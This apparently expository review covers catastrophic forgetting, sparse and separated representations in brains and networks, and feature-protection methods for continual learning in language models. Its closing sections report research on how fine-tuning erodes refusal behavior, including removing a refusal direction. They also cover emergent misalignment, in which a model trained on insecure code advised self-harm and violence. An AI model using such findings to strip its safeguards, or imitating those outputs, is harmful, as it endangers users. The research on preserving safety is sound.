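Unlike memory layers, which restrict which weights can change, another approach lets many weights change but restricts how the model's internal features change. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features correspond to a single concept more often than the model's individual units do, because superposition often makes one unit respond to many unrelated concepts.

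Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Features* that protecting individual weights works poorly in language models because a neuron's output typically involves many features. In Gemma-2 9B, the typical neuron's output involved 500 to 1,350 features, depending on the layer. Protecting a neuron's weights for one task therefore also restricts many features that a later task may need to change.

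Their method uses a fixed, pretrained sparse autoencoder. Before each new task, it runs the task's training data through the original model and gives every feature a relevance m between 0 and 1, according to how active the feature is. Features similar to the active ones get intermediate values. It then adds two penalties to the training error, where d is a feature's average change from the original model:

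- The protect penalty, (1 − m) × max(0, d − ε_s)², applies when a feature that the task does not use changes by more than a budget ε_s.
- The guide penalty, max(0, ε_p·m − d)², applies when a feature that the task uses changes too little.

With a budget of 0.1, an irrelevant feature that changes by 0.08 incurs no penalty, and one that changes by 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.04. Without the guide penalty, the model could avoid forgetting by learning nothing. The method averages both penalties over all features and multiplies each by a constant that sets its strength.

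This version stores only the list of relevance values and no old data. The list takes 197 kilobytes per task, whereas EWC, which protects weights, needs 6.5 gigabytes. But this version measures change only on the new task's text, so it does not directly check how the model responds to old inputs. A second version stores the model's activations for 200 training examples from each old task and penalizes changes to any feature on those examples.

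Ning and colleagues tested both on TRACE, the sequence of eight tasks that Chen and colleagues used, and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. They compared them with SAE-FD, a method that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, had introduced a month earlier. SAE-FD also stores old activations and trains the model to reproduce their features. All the methods trained LoRA weights, and the scores below are averages over all tasks at the end of the sequence, out of 100:

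| Method | TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | TRACE, Llama-3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without protection | 37.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| EWC | 52.4 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| Feature protection, no stored data | 53.9 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Feature protection, stored activations | 55.9 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| SAE-FD | 56.5 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| O-LoRA | 62.7 | 60.2 | 50.9 |

On TRACE with Gemma, the version without stored data beat EWC by 1.5 points, which is no more than the variation between training runs. O-LoRA, which uses orthogonal updates, scored higher than that version in all three tests, but its storage grows with every task. The version with stored activations was clearly the best on MedCL and roughly matched SAE-FD on TRACE, with about a third of SAE-FD's computing time per step.

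Two further measurements support Ning and colleagues' explanation. They trained a classifier to predict, from the direction of a unit's output, which of two tasks the unit was most relevant to. It scored 0.87–0.88 for sparse-autoencoder features and 0.50, no better than guessing, for neurons. They also estimated how much protecting one task restricts another. Protecting neurons restricted the other task's features 91–96% as strongly as the protected task's own features, compared with 43–61% when features were protected. Such a large difference in selectivity should have produced a clearer lead over EWC on TRACE, so overlap between weights probably explains only part of the forgetting.

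Results on image models also suggest a reliance on old data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) trains a new sparse autoencoder after each task and uses it to decide which changes to penalize for each stored image. Starting from a pretrained model, the full method scored 76% on CIFAR-100, about 12 points above the best conventional method. With no retraining on stored images and only the latest set of penalties, the score fell to 28%. The full method also saves a set of images and activations after every task, so it stores more than its competitors. Results for networks trained from scratch were mixed.

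Keeping a feature stable may also not preserve an ability. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in the language model Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it. What a model knows and what it tends to produce can therefore depend on different features, so a method that protects one may not protect the other.

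### Skills, long sequences and large models

In the memory-layer experiments, models mostly learned facts, which a developer could instead store in a database for the model to search. Lin and colleagues name coding and reasoning as the goal but did not test them. Skills may be harder to add this way. One fact can fit in 25 slots that the model rarely reads when processing ordinary text, but improving at programming or reasoning may require changes to the general-purpose slots that TF-IDF avoids. Ning and colleagues did test arithmetic and code completion, which provides some evidence on how feature protection works for skills.

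Long sequences are a problem because the background counts never change, so the score steers training away from slots that web text uses but not from slots that hold recently learned facts. If each fact changed 500 random slots out of a million, 1,000 facts would change about 39% of the table at least once, and 10,000 facts would change 99%. Real facts on similar subjects would overlap sooner. Ning and colleagues' sequences had only eight or ten tasks.

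The memory experiments used models of 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest language model in the feature-protection tests had nine billion. Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger models forget less, so sparse updates may help them less. The benefit can also vary between models of similar size. Llama forgot much less than Gemma under unprotected LoRA, and feature protection without stored data added only two points to Llama's result on TRACE.

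Lin and colleagues' held-out tests covered factual questions, arithmetic and common sense, but not refusals of harmful requests. If the model rarely reads the slots that refusals depend on when processing web text, TF-IDF would not protect those slots from updates unless the background sample also included harmful requests.

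## What separation costs in generalization

With sparse updates, Gupta and colleagues' model forgot almost nothing but gained less on the medical exam than LoRA did. Three decades earlier, Robert French had predicted a different drawback in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, arguing that a network whose codes overlap less would forget less but lose some of its ability to generalize.

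French's extreme case was a look-up table, which can take new rows without disturbing old ones but has no answer for an item it doesn't contain. He also argued that a network generalizes best when as much information as possible takes part in producing the answer. Sharpening discards some of that information by forcing each input through a few active units, though he had not yet measured the loss.

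The dot-product formula supports him for a single pair of items, since the same overlap that helps generalization also causes interference. But a network learns many pairs, and overlap can help some, such as the robin and the sparrow, while harming others, such as 1+5 and 2+5. Whether a method sacrifices generalization therefore depends on which overlap it removes.

### Sharpened codes and narrow receptive fields

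Stephan Lewandowsky tested French's prediction and presented the results at a 1993 workshop. According to French's summary, Lewandowsky studied the relation between interference and generalization mathematically and in several simulations. He found that semi-distributed codes could greatly reduce interference without weakening generalization, but only with some methods.

Activation sharpening, one of the methods that worked, made the final weights more robust but did not change the hidden units' response surfaces (how strongly each unit responds to every possible input). In models with static hidden units, whose responses are fixed in advance, generalization suffered when the modeller reduced interference by removing the overlap between the units' receptive fields, the ranges of inputs to which they respond.

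ALCOVE's hidden units, whose fields get narrower as the constant c increases, show why narrow fields are costly. Suppose that one unit sits at a learned item, a new item of the same kind lies at distance 0.5, and an item that needs a different answer lies at distance 2:

| c | Response to the similar item | Response to the conflicting item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.7% | Almost 0 |

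Raising c from 1 to 3 removes nearly all the harmful response and about two thirds of the useful one. Raising it to 10 hardly reduces interference further, but leaves the network with almost no response to the similar item. Static units cannot move to fill the gaps between their fields.

An ordinary hidden unit can generalize to unfamiliar inputs because it responds to every input on one side of a boundary, however far away. A unit that detects feathers, for example, will respond to a bird the network was not trained on. Backpropagation also tends to give similar codes to items that need the same answer, and sharpening then strengthens the units those codes already share. This is probably why sharpening did not hurt generalization in Lewandowsky's simulations.

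The summary gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unknown. Later evidence was less favorable. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews work on combinatorial domains, in which items are built from recurring parts, as sentences are from words. Sparse codes reduced interference there, but the networks generalized less well to new examples and were worse at telling items apart. Generalizing in these domains means reusing the parts, so the codes for different items have to overlap. Lewandowsky's result therefore shows that the cost is avoidable in some cases, and French's claim that it is inevitable was too strong.

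Lewandowsky also reduced interference by changing only the input code, from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1. If half the units in each pattern are on, two unrelated patterns overlap by 50% on average with the old code and by zero with the new one, because agreements and disagreements cancel out. The new code doesn't help with similar patterns. In the addition network, 1+5 and 2+5 differ in two of 28 input units, so their overlap with the new code is 24/28, or 86%, the same as with the old one.

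### Remembering too much

Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) argued in *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference* that a network can avoid interference entirely but, in doing so, lose the ability to distinguish what it has learned from what it has never seen. They called this catastrophic remembering.

Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) found that networks close to an "ideal" geometry don't suffer interference if the training items come from a learnable function, not arbitrary pairings, and the network has seen either a representative sample or enough successive sets of items. New items then fit the function the network has already learned, so training on them overwrites little, as in McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks.

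French's 1999 review illustrates the cost with a network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. The accuracy of the reproduction shows whether a pattern is familiar. In one example, the network has three inputs, three outputs and no hidden layer, and its weights start at zero. After it learns to reproduce (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), it turns (0,0,1) into (0,0,0), which correctly marks that pattern as new. But it reproduces (1,1,0) perfectly, although it was never trained on that pattern. Once it also learns (0,0,1), it reproduces every possible input and can no longer recognize anything as new.

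According to Sharkey and Sharkey, networks that divide the function into local pieces can tell old items from new ones, but new training easily disrupts them. This contradicts French's simple trade-off, in which networks forget less as their codes become more local. The two claims may concern different kinds of locality. A look-up table gives each item its own row, but a network that assigns units to regions of the input can still receive a conflicting item in a region it has already learned.

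Sharkey and Sharkey's own solution was a neural version of a look-up table, which guarantees both retention and discrimination. It needs a lot of memory, but they reported that it used no more than the other proposed solutions. A look-up table is a demanding benchmark for the addition network, which has 28 × 50 + 50 × 24 = 2,600 weights, not counting biases. A table of the 17 ones facts and the 17 twos facts, with 52 numbers for each, would need only 1,768 numbers and would retain every fact, but it could not answer sums it hadn't stored, such as 3+5.

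Catastrophic remembering matters more for some tasks than for others. A network that does arithmetic doesn't need to distinguish sums it was trained on from new ones, but a network that stores memories of events does need to distinguish old events from new ones.

### How many neurons should fire

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied how the fraction of active neurons affects discrimination and generalization. They defined discrimination as responding differently to similar inputs, and generalization as responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input.

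Their model has neurons with random connections to several sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context. A simple task shows why a brain needs such neurons. Suppose an animal should approach tone 1 in room 1 and tone 2 in room 2, and avoid each tone in the other room. If one unit codes the tone as 1 or −1 and another codes the room in the same way, a linear readout gives the score

score = w₁ × tone + w₂ × room + b

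The two "approach" scores add up to 2b, as do the two "avoid" scores, so no choice of weights can make both approach scores positive and both avoid scores negative. A neuron that fires only when the sum of the tone and room inputs exceeds 1.5 responds to just one of the four combinations. Adding this neuron as an input to the readout makes the task solvable.

The neurons' threshold sets the coding level, the average fraction of neurons active for an input. A high threshold separates similar inputs but also amplifies noise, so two noisy versions of the same input may get quite different codes. Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level depends on the task but was close to 10% in the realistic cases they analyzed.

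Shen and colleagues' approximation for overlap, a^(1−s) at activity a and input similarity s, gives a rough picture of why the best value lies between the extremes. Suppose a noisy repeat of an input is 90% similar to the original, and a different input is 50% similar:

| Units active | Overlap with the noisy repeat | Overlap with the different input | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91% | 63% | 28 |
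| 20% | 85% | 45% | 40 |
| 5% | 74% | 22% | 52 |
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 3% | 47 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 1% | 39 |

The gap between the noisy repeat's overlap with the original and the different input's overlap with it is widest when about 2% of neurons are active. Below that, the different input has almost no overlap left to lose, while the noisy repeat's overlap keeps falling. If repeats are only 70% similar to the original and the other inputs are unrelated to it, the gap is widest at about 18%. These figures don't account for random neuron failures, which do more damage when few neurons are active and so favor a denser code.

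*Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* found a similar optimum of 10–15% in a model of the dentate gyrus. When new neurons continually replaced old ones, the optimum fell to 4–5%. The real dentate gyrus is even sparser, which would suit a region that leaves most generalization to the neocortex.

Flies face the same trade-off. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers what would happen if each odor activated only one of the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells. The fly could encode just 2,000 odors, and it would miss an odor whenever its cell failed to fire. With 100 active cells there are about 10^171 possible codes, and a few failures make little difference. Natural odors are also complex mixtures, so a fly benefits when similar mixtures share some cells.

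The case for sparse codes relies heavily on tasks that involve sorting random patterns into categories. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared such tasks with ones whose answer varies smoothly, such as predicting where a moving arm will be next. Its model has a large layer of randomly connected neurons, with a threshold that sets the coding level, and a readout that learns from examples. The best coding level for random categories stayed below 10% regardless of the number of patterns, the noise or the number of input variables, but it was much higher for slowly varying functions.

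Dense codes do better on the smooth tasks because learning has to spread further from the training examples. In the categorization tasks, a test input is a noisy copy of a training input, so its code only needs to overlap strongly with that of its own training pattern and weakly with those of other patterns. In the smooth tasks, test inputs can lie anywhere. Xie and colleagues trained those networks on as few as 30 examples, so many test inputs were some distance from all of them. With a sparse code, such an input overlaps little with any example, so the network has little basis for an answer. The advantage of dense codes was greatest when training examples were scarce.

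This may explain why activity is sparse in the fly's mushroom body, which links odors to outcomes, and often dense in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. It also suggests that the memory-layer tests on isolated trivia facts favored sparse updates, since learning one such fact helps little with learning another. However, Xie and colleagues' networks learned each task in one go, so their results show how much sparse codes reduce generalization but not whether they reduce forgetting.

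### How similar the tasks are

The benefit of separation also depends on how the new task relates to the old one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) begins with two experiments on image networks that seem to contradict each other.

In the first experiment, a network learned to tell apart two animals, such as cats and horses, or two objects, such as ships and trucks, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less when both pairs were of the same kind, so similarity seemed to help. In the second experiment, a network learned four categories, two animals and two objects, and then trained on two new animals or two new objects. It forgot more about the categories that resembled the new ones, so similarity seemed to hurt.

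Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network learned in the first task. Training only on animals doesn't push a network to represent objects differently, so its codes for the two kinds overlap. A network that has learned both kinds represents them differently, so training on one barely affects the other. Similarity therefore depends on the network's codes as well as on the images. To test this, they added an "other" category to the first task, made up of assorted images from outside both tasks. This pushed the network to give unfamiliar images different codes, and it could reduce forgetting.

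They also found that most forgetting happens in the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their values from before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first. This justified a simple model in which the features are frozen after the first task and only the output weights learn. In that model, the change in an old answer is at most the product of the learning rate, the size of the overlap with the new data, and the size of the error on the new data, so forgetting requires both overlap and error. Very different tasks have little overlap and nearly identical tasks produce little error, so forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity. Experiments that gradually blended the images of one task into another showed the same pattern.

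The dot-product formula gives the same pattern for two items. Let their codes have length 1 and a dot product of s. Training on A to give an answer of 1 leaves B with an answer of s. Suppose that B's right answer resembles A's to the same degree as their codes do, so that it equals s plus a random part with variance 1 − s². Correcting B then shifts A by s times that random part, and the average squared shift is s²(1 − s²). If B instead needs the opposite answer, −1, the shift is −s(1 + s):

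| Overlap of the codes (s) | Average squared shift, answers as alike as the codes | Squared shift, opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

The damage peaks at an overlap of about 0.7 and then disappears when the answers are related, but it keeps growing with overlap when they are opposite. French's "mavericks" in Congress are an example of opposite answers, as is fine-tuning a model to comply with requests like those it learned to refuse.

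Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, refined the pattern by separating two kinds of task similarity. They analyzed a "student" network that learns to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. The teachers can be similar in their features (the weights into the hidden layer) or in their readouts (the weights out of it). Intermediate feature similarity caused the most forgetting, as Ramasesh and colleagues had found. But the two kinds of similarity interacted in complex ways, and their effects changed as training on the second task continued, so a single measure of task similarity is not enough to predict forgetting.

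### People who merge tasks and people who split them

People also trade off reusing old knowledge against protecting it. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference during continual learning*, Holton and colleagues (2025) trained people and artificial neural networks on a sequence of tasks, then retested them on the first. When the second task resembled the first, both learned it faster but showed more interference on returning to the first task. The similar tasks still differed in part, so they fall near the middle of Ramasesh and colleagues' range of task similarity, not at the end where similarity is harmless.

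Some participants reused what they had learned in the first task, which helped them with the second but caused interference. Others kept the tasks apart, which avoided interference but helped them less with the second task. Networks reproduced both patterns, depending on whether their training encouraged shared or separate codes. This is the closest human evidence for the trade-off that French described.

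French's 1999 review describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after a fixed delay. Rats that learned a 40-second delay and then an 8-second one relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had completely forgotten it. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch quickly between them, even after a long period with only one. One interpretation is that the rats formed separate codes for the two delays only when they learned them together.

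Separate codes need not be sparse. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch et al., 2022) compares two solutions that a network can learn when the context determines which feature of a stimulus matters. In the "lazy" solution, random connections expand the input into many dimensions, much as in models of the dentate gyrus. In the "rich" solution, the hidden units learn structured codes that emphasize the relevant feature in each context, and the codes for different contexts lie in orthogonal subspaces. The lazy solution is faster to learn, but the rich one is more robust. Brain scans of people and recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques fitted the rich solution better.

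Orthogonal codes can avoid some of the cost of separation. Suppose feature x matters in context 1 and feature y matters in context 2. If a network represents stimuli as (x, 0) in the first context and (0, y) in the second, codes from different contexts always have a dot product of zero, so neither task can disturb the other through the readout. Within a context, stimuli with similar values of the relevant feature have similar codes, so learning about one carries over to the other. The network loses only transfer between the tasks, and that loss is larger when the tasks have more in common.

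*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar contrast. Neurons that mix features at random make many combinations of features easy to tell apart but generalize poorly, while neurons tuned only to what the task requires generalize well but distinguish fewer combinations.

### Units, capacity and learning speed

Separation also uses up resources, even when generalization survives. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, gave several methods about the same number of trainable parameters and compared them on handwritten digits, bird photographs and sound clips. Their sparse network passed its input through a large, fixed layer in which only some units could be active. The scores below measure accuracy on everything learned so far, where 1 means as good as a network trained on all the data at once:

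| Test | Ordinary network | Sparse network | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data with the features scrambled differently each time | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| One new class at a time | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Images then sounds, or the reverse | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The sparse network beat the ordinary one only when new classes arrived one at a time. In the scrambling test on birds, it scored 0.76 on newly learned material, against 0.92 for the ordinary network, and also retained less of the first session. When Kemker and colleagues let the number of parameters vary, the sparse network sometimes improved significantly, but it needed 40 times the memory.

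In Bricken and colleagues' tests, the FlyModel also lost accuracy when it had fewer hidden units. A large sparse layer takes less computation than a dense one of the same size if the computer can skip the inactive units, but the computer still has to store all the weights.

Codes that are too sparse also carry too little information. In a layer of 1,000 units, only 1,000 patterns have a single active unit, so each can carry at most about 10 bits. The limit rises to about 78 bits with 10 active units and about 464 with 100. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* found that a single active output unit was best in a model optimized only for the number of patterns stored. It cautions that a brain may avoid such extreme sparseness because it reduces the information in each pattern, weakens generalization and leaves the network vulnerable to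 noise and damage.

A network that represents a new task separately from earlier ones has to learn it without the help that overlap gives. Overlap helps most when the tasks are compatible, which is also when separation protects least, because learning the new task would have done little damage to the old ones.

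## Whether values and skills are represented apart

Later training can be kept away from a system's values only if those values are stored separately from its skills. In people, the main evidence for such separation comes from brain damage, which can remove one ability and spare another. In language models, researchers look for directions in the weights or activations that affect only safety.

### Skills, events and conduct in people

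Learning a skill and remembering an event depend on different parts of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides, and afterwards Molaison formed almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he did not remember having tried the task before.

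In 1996, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire reported the opposite loss as well. Their participants practiced predicting rain or sunshine from cards only loosely linked to the weather. Patients with amnesia improved at first about as fast as healthy people but remembered little of the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum (a structure deep in the brain that supports habits), remembered the session but did not improve.

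People can also behave badly while keeping their social and moral knowledge. In 1985 the neurologists Eslinger and Damasio described a patient called EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumor. His intelligence scores stayed well above average, but he went bankrupt, lost jobs and made ruinous personal decisions. In later tests he could still list ways to handle a social situation, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. Two adults who had suffered similar damage before 16 months of age did badly on such tests despite normal general intelligence. The prefrontal cortex may therefore be needed to acquire social and moral knowledge and to act on it later, but not to retain it.

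These cases are weak evidence that values are stored separately from skills. Prefrontal damage also disrupts planning and emotional reactions, which people need for more than moral behavior. Lesions show which regions an ability depends on, but not whether learning a new skill changes the neurons that support an old value.

### Pattern separation in reward learning

One line of research connects pattern separation to value, but only in the sense of expected reward. According to *Dissociable neural systems of sequence learning*, rodents with hippocampal lesions have trouble learning what a specific combination of cues predicts, but not what a single cue predicts. In *Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning*, Ballard, Wagner and McClure (2019) looked for the same distinction in people.

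They scanned 32 people who had to press a button quickly when a target appeared, for 25 cents a time. Each trial began with one or two of three pictures (A, B and C), such as a face or a house. The target followed on 70% of trials that showed A and B together or C alone, but on only 30% of trials that showed A and C together or B alone. The presence of any one picture was therefore uninformative. As with the tones and rooms earlier, no weighted sum of the single pictures gives the right predictions, so predicting the target requires a separate value for each combination.

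People partly kept the values of overlapping cues separate. In the model that best fitted their reaction times, about 44% of each change in a cue's value spilled over to cues that shared a picture with it, which is the kind of interference that overlap produces.

Ballard and colleagues compared activity patterns in the hippocampus and four cortical regions. Cues that shared a picture had more similar patterns than cues that did not in the cortical regions, but not in the hippocampus. The more the hippocampal patterns overlapped, the less the striatum's response to unexpected outcomes reflected separate values for combinations of pictures. This correlation links separation to a learning signal in the brain, but overlap did not predict, in any region, how much people's behavior relied on the combinations.

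The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, grouped cues by value. Its patterns were more alike for cues that predicted the target equally well, and they did not reliably identify individual cues. The hippocampus instead gave cues of similar value more distinct patterns. Both tendencies grew stronger during learning.

This "value" is only the chance that a target will appear. People learned it within 40 trials and relearned it when the pictures changed roles. A moral value is a standard for conduct, and people may hold to it even when breaking it would benefit them. A region that tracks expected reward does not necessarily represent such standards. Pattern separation in this task keeps situations apart so that each can have its own value, rather than keeping values apart from skills.

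Reward learning is also linked to event memory. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, dopamine neurons in rats with hippocampal lesions failed to signal changes in reward, though they responded almost normally to the cues that predicted it. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* that a model of rats' choices worked best when it replayed surprising rewards more often than others.

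A direct test would measure how people represent a moral commitment, teach them skills that overlap with it to varying degrees, and then check whether the commitment had changed. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Researchers can test this in language models by copying a model, training the copies differently and comparing every weight. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety alignment occupies its own subspace, a set of directions in which the weights can change. If it did, a developer could prevent later training from changing the weights in those directions without losing anything else.

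They built a candidate subspace in three steps:

1. They subtracted the weights of the original model, W₀, from those of the aligned model, W_A. The difference, Δ_A = W_A − W₀, is the total change that alignment made.
2. They applied singular value decomposition to each weight matrix in Δ_A. This splits a change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by size.
3. They kept the k largest directions as the columns of a matrix U, and used them to build a projection, P = U·Uᵀ.

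They then fine-tuned the aligned model, which changed its weights by a further amount Δ_T, and used P to split that change:

projected onto the subspace: W_A + P·Δ_T

projected away from it: W_A + (Δ_T − P·Δ_T)

Suppose alignment moved two weights mainly along (1, 0), and later training changes them by (3, 4). Projecting this change onto the subspace spanned by (1, 0) gives (3, 0), and subtracting that leaves (0, 4). The part inside the subspace accounts for 9 of the 25 units of squared length, or 36% of what Ponkshe and colleagues call the update's energy.

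Ponkshe and colleagues trained copies of five Llama and Qwen models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. Both kinds of training had about the same share of their energy in the subspace, and the share was about the same in random subspaces of equal size. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should have had more of its energy there than useful training.

The directions still mattered for behavior. Keeping only the part of the math update that lay along the largest alignment directions usually preserved more of the gain in math than keeping a random part with the same energy. The same was true of harmful training and harmfulness, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 5. The table below, calculated from their scores, gives the share of each fine-tuning effect that survived when the projection kept a quarter of the possible directions:

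| Model | Math gain, alignment directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harm, alignment directions | Rise in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along the alignment directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. Results from the two smallest models fit this well, since the alignment directions about doubled both effects. In the three larger models, the advantage over random directions was bigger for harm than for math, so the directions may be partly specific to harm. The math figures for these models are rough, though, because a difference of 0.01 in accuracy amounts to 9–14% of the gain.

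They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and math accuracy. Removing alignment directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. In further checks on two of the models, general knowledge scores held steady and the models rarely refused harmless questions, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal explains the results. Removing the directions one layer at a time didn't separate math learning from harmful learning either.

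Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so its largest directions might reflect that more than safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on models they had trained only on safe answers, with similar results. That training did not make the models very safe, which weakens the check. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score was 4.27 before any alignment, 3.54 after their safety tuning, and 1.74 in the version its developer had aligned.

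### Overlap between updates and between prompts

A safety subspace might exist outside the largest alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the different updates with each other. Their measure of overlap is 0 when two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when they are identical. For example, if two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space share two directions and are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is 0.2. Random subspaces of that size have an average overlap of 0.1.

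The updates from alignment and harmful training were not the pair that shared the most directions in any model or layer, even though harmful training partly undoes alignment. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between harmful and useful training, possibly because both started from the same aligned model and used the same fine-tuning procedure.

The models' activations showed a similar pattern. Math questions and two sets of harmful prompts all produced activity in overlapping subspaces, and the activity from the two harmful sets was sometimes less similar to each other than to the activity from the math questions.

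Other researchers have found that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, arguing that a direction can control refusal in one version of a model without being specific to safety or staying the same after more training. Their overlap measure would also probably miss a single special direction. If harmful and useful prompts shared 49 of their 50 main directions, the overlap would be 0.98, but the remaining direction could still determine whether the model refuses.

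### Safety gradients and task gradients

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reached a conclusion that sounds different. They compared gradients for safe answers with gradients for math and code in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. A gradient gives the direction in which training would move the weights at a particular moment.

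Safety gradients were concentrated in very few directions. The table shows how much of each gradient's energy lay in its ten largest directions:

| Model | Safety | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

A single safety example recovered most of the gradient directions found with a full batch. Part of the reason may be that refusals are so alike. The example that Zhang, Ma and colleagues used in their training method answers a request to bypass safety checks with a stock apology. Math solutions vary much more, so their gradients would spread out even if the model stored both abilities in the same way. The compact gradient for refusals therefore doesn't imply that the model represents its values compactly.

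They also measured the cosine between the gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine between the harmful-training and safety gradients was strongly negative. For math and code, they describe the cosine with the safety gradient as mostly negative, but also as oscillating around zero and frequently dropping below it, so these tasks conflict with safety less than harmful training does. The milder conflict could still be systematic. Two random gradients in a model with eight billion weights would have a cosine within about 0.00001 of zero, so even a small negative value would be far from chance if it persisted.

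Safety did decline as models learned ordinary skills. They measured the share of malicious instructions that a model failed to refuse:

| Training data for Llama-3.1 8B | Before training | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| Code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 100% |

Neither the math nor the code data was meant to teach the model to comply with malicious instructions.

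### Opposed is not the same as separate

One set of results seems to show a safety subspace and the other seems to rule it out, mostly because the two teams measured different things.

Ponkshe and colleagues measured the total change that training makes to the weights, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured gradients at single steps. Each gradient can have few directions while the total change has many, because the directions can shift during training. For example, if three steps each change a matrix along one new direction, the total change covers three directions. The method that Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose for protecting safety allows for these shifts by recomputing the safety directions as training proceeds.

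The number of directions removed also differed. Ten directions are about 0.7% of those in a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix, while the quarter used in the table for the five models would be 384. Removing ten could leave most of a useful update intact even if removing hundreds would ruin it.

More importantly, opposed gradients are evidence of overlap. Take a safety gradient of (1, 0) and three possible gradients for a new task:

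| Task gradient | Cosine with safety | Effect of a small training step on safety |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | None |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | Some damage |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | The most damage a step of that size can do |

If safety and skills were stored apart, the cosine would be close to zero and learning math would not affect refusals. A negative cosine means that the task pushes the same weights in the opposite direction. The overlap measure of Ponkshe and colleagues ignores the sign, so it would give the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) the maximum score of 1.

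The findings are compatible. A model's refusals may depend strongly on a few directions at any one moment, but those directions are also useful for other tasks, and ordinary training moves the weights along them. Both teams studied Qwen-2.5 7B, but nobody has applied both measurements to the same training run. Doing so would show how quickly the safety directions move.

### Bad code and bad advice

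Narrow training can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

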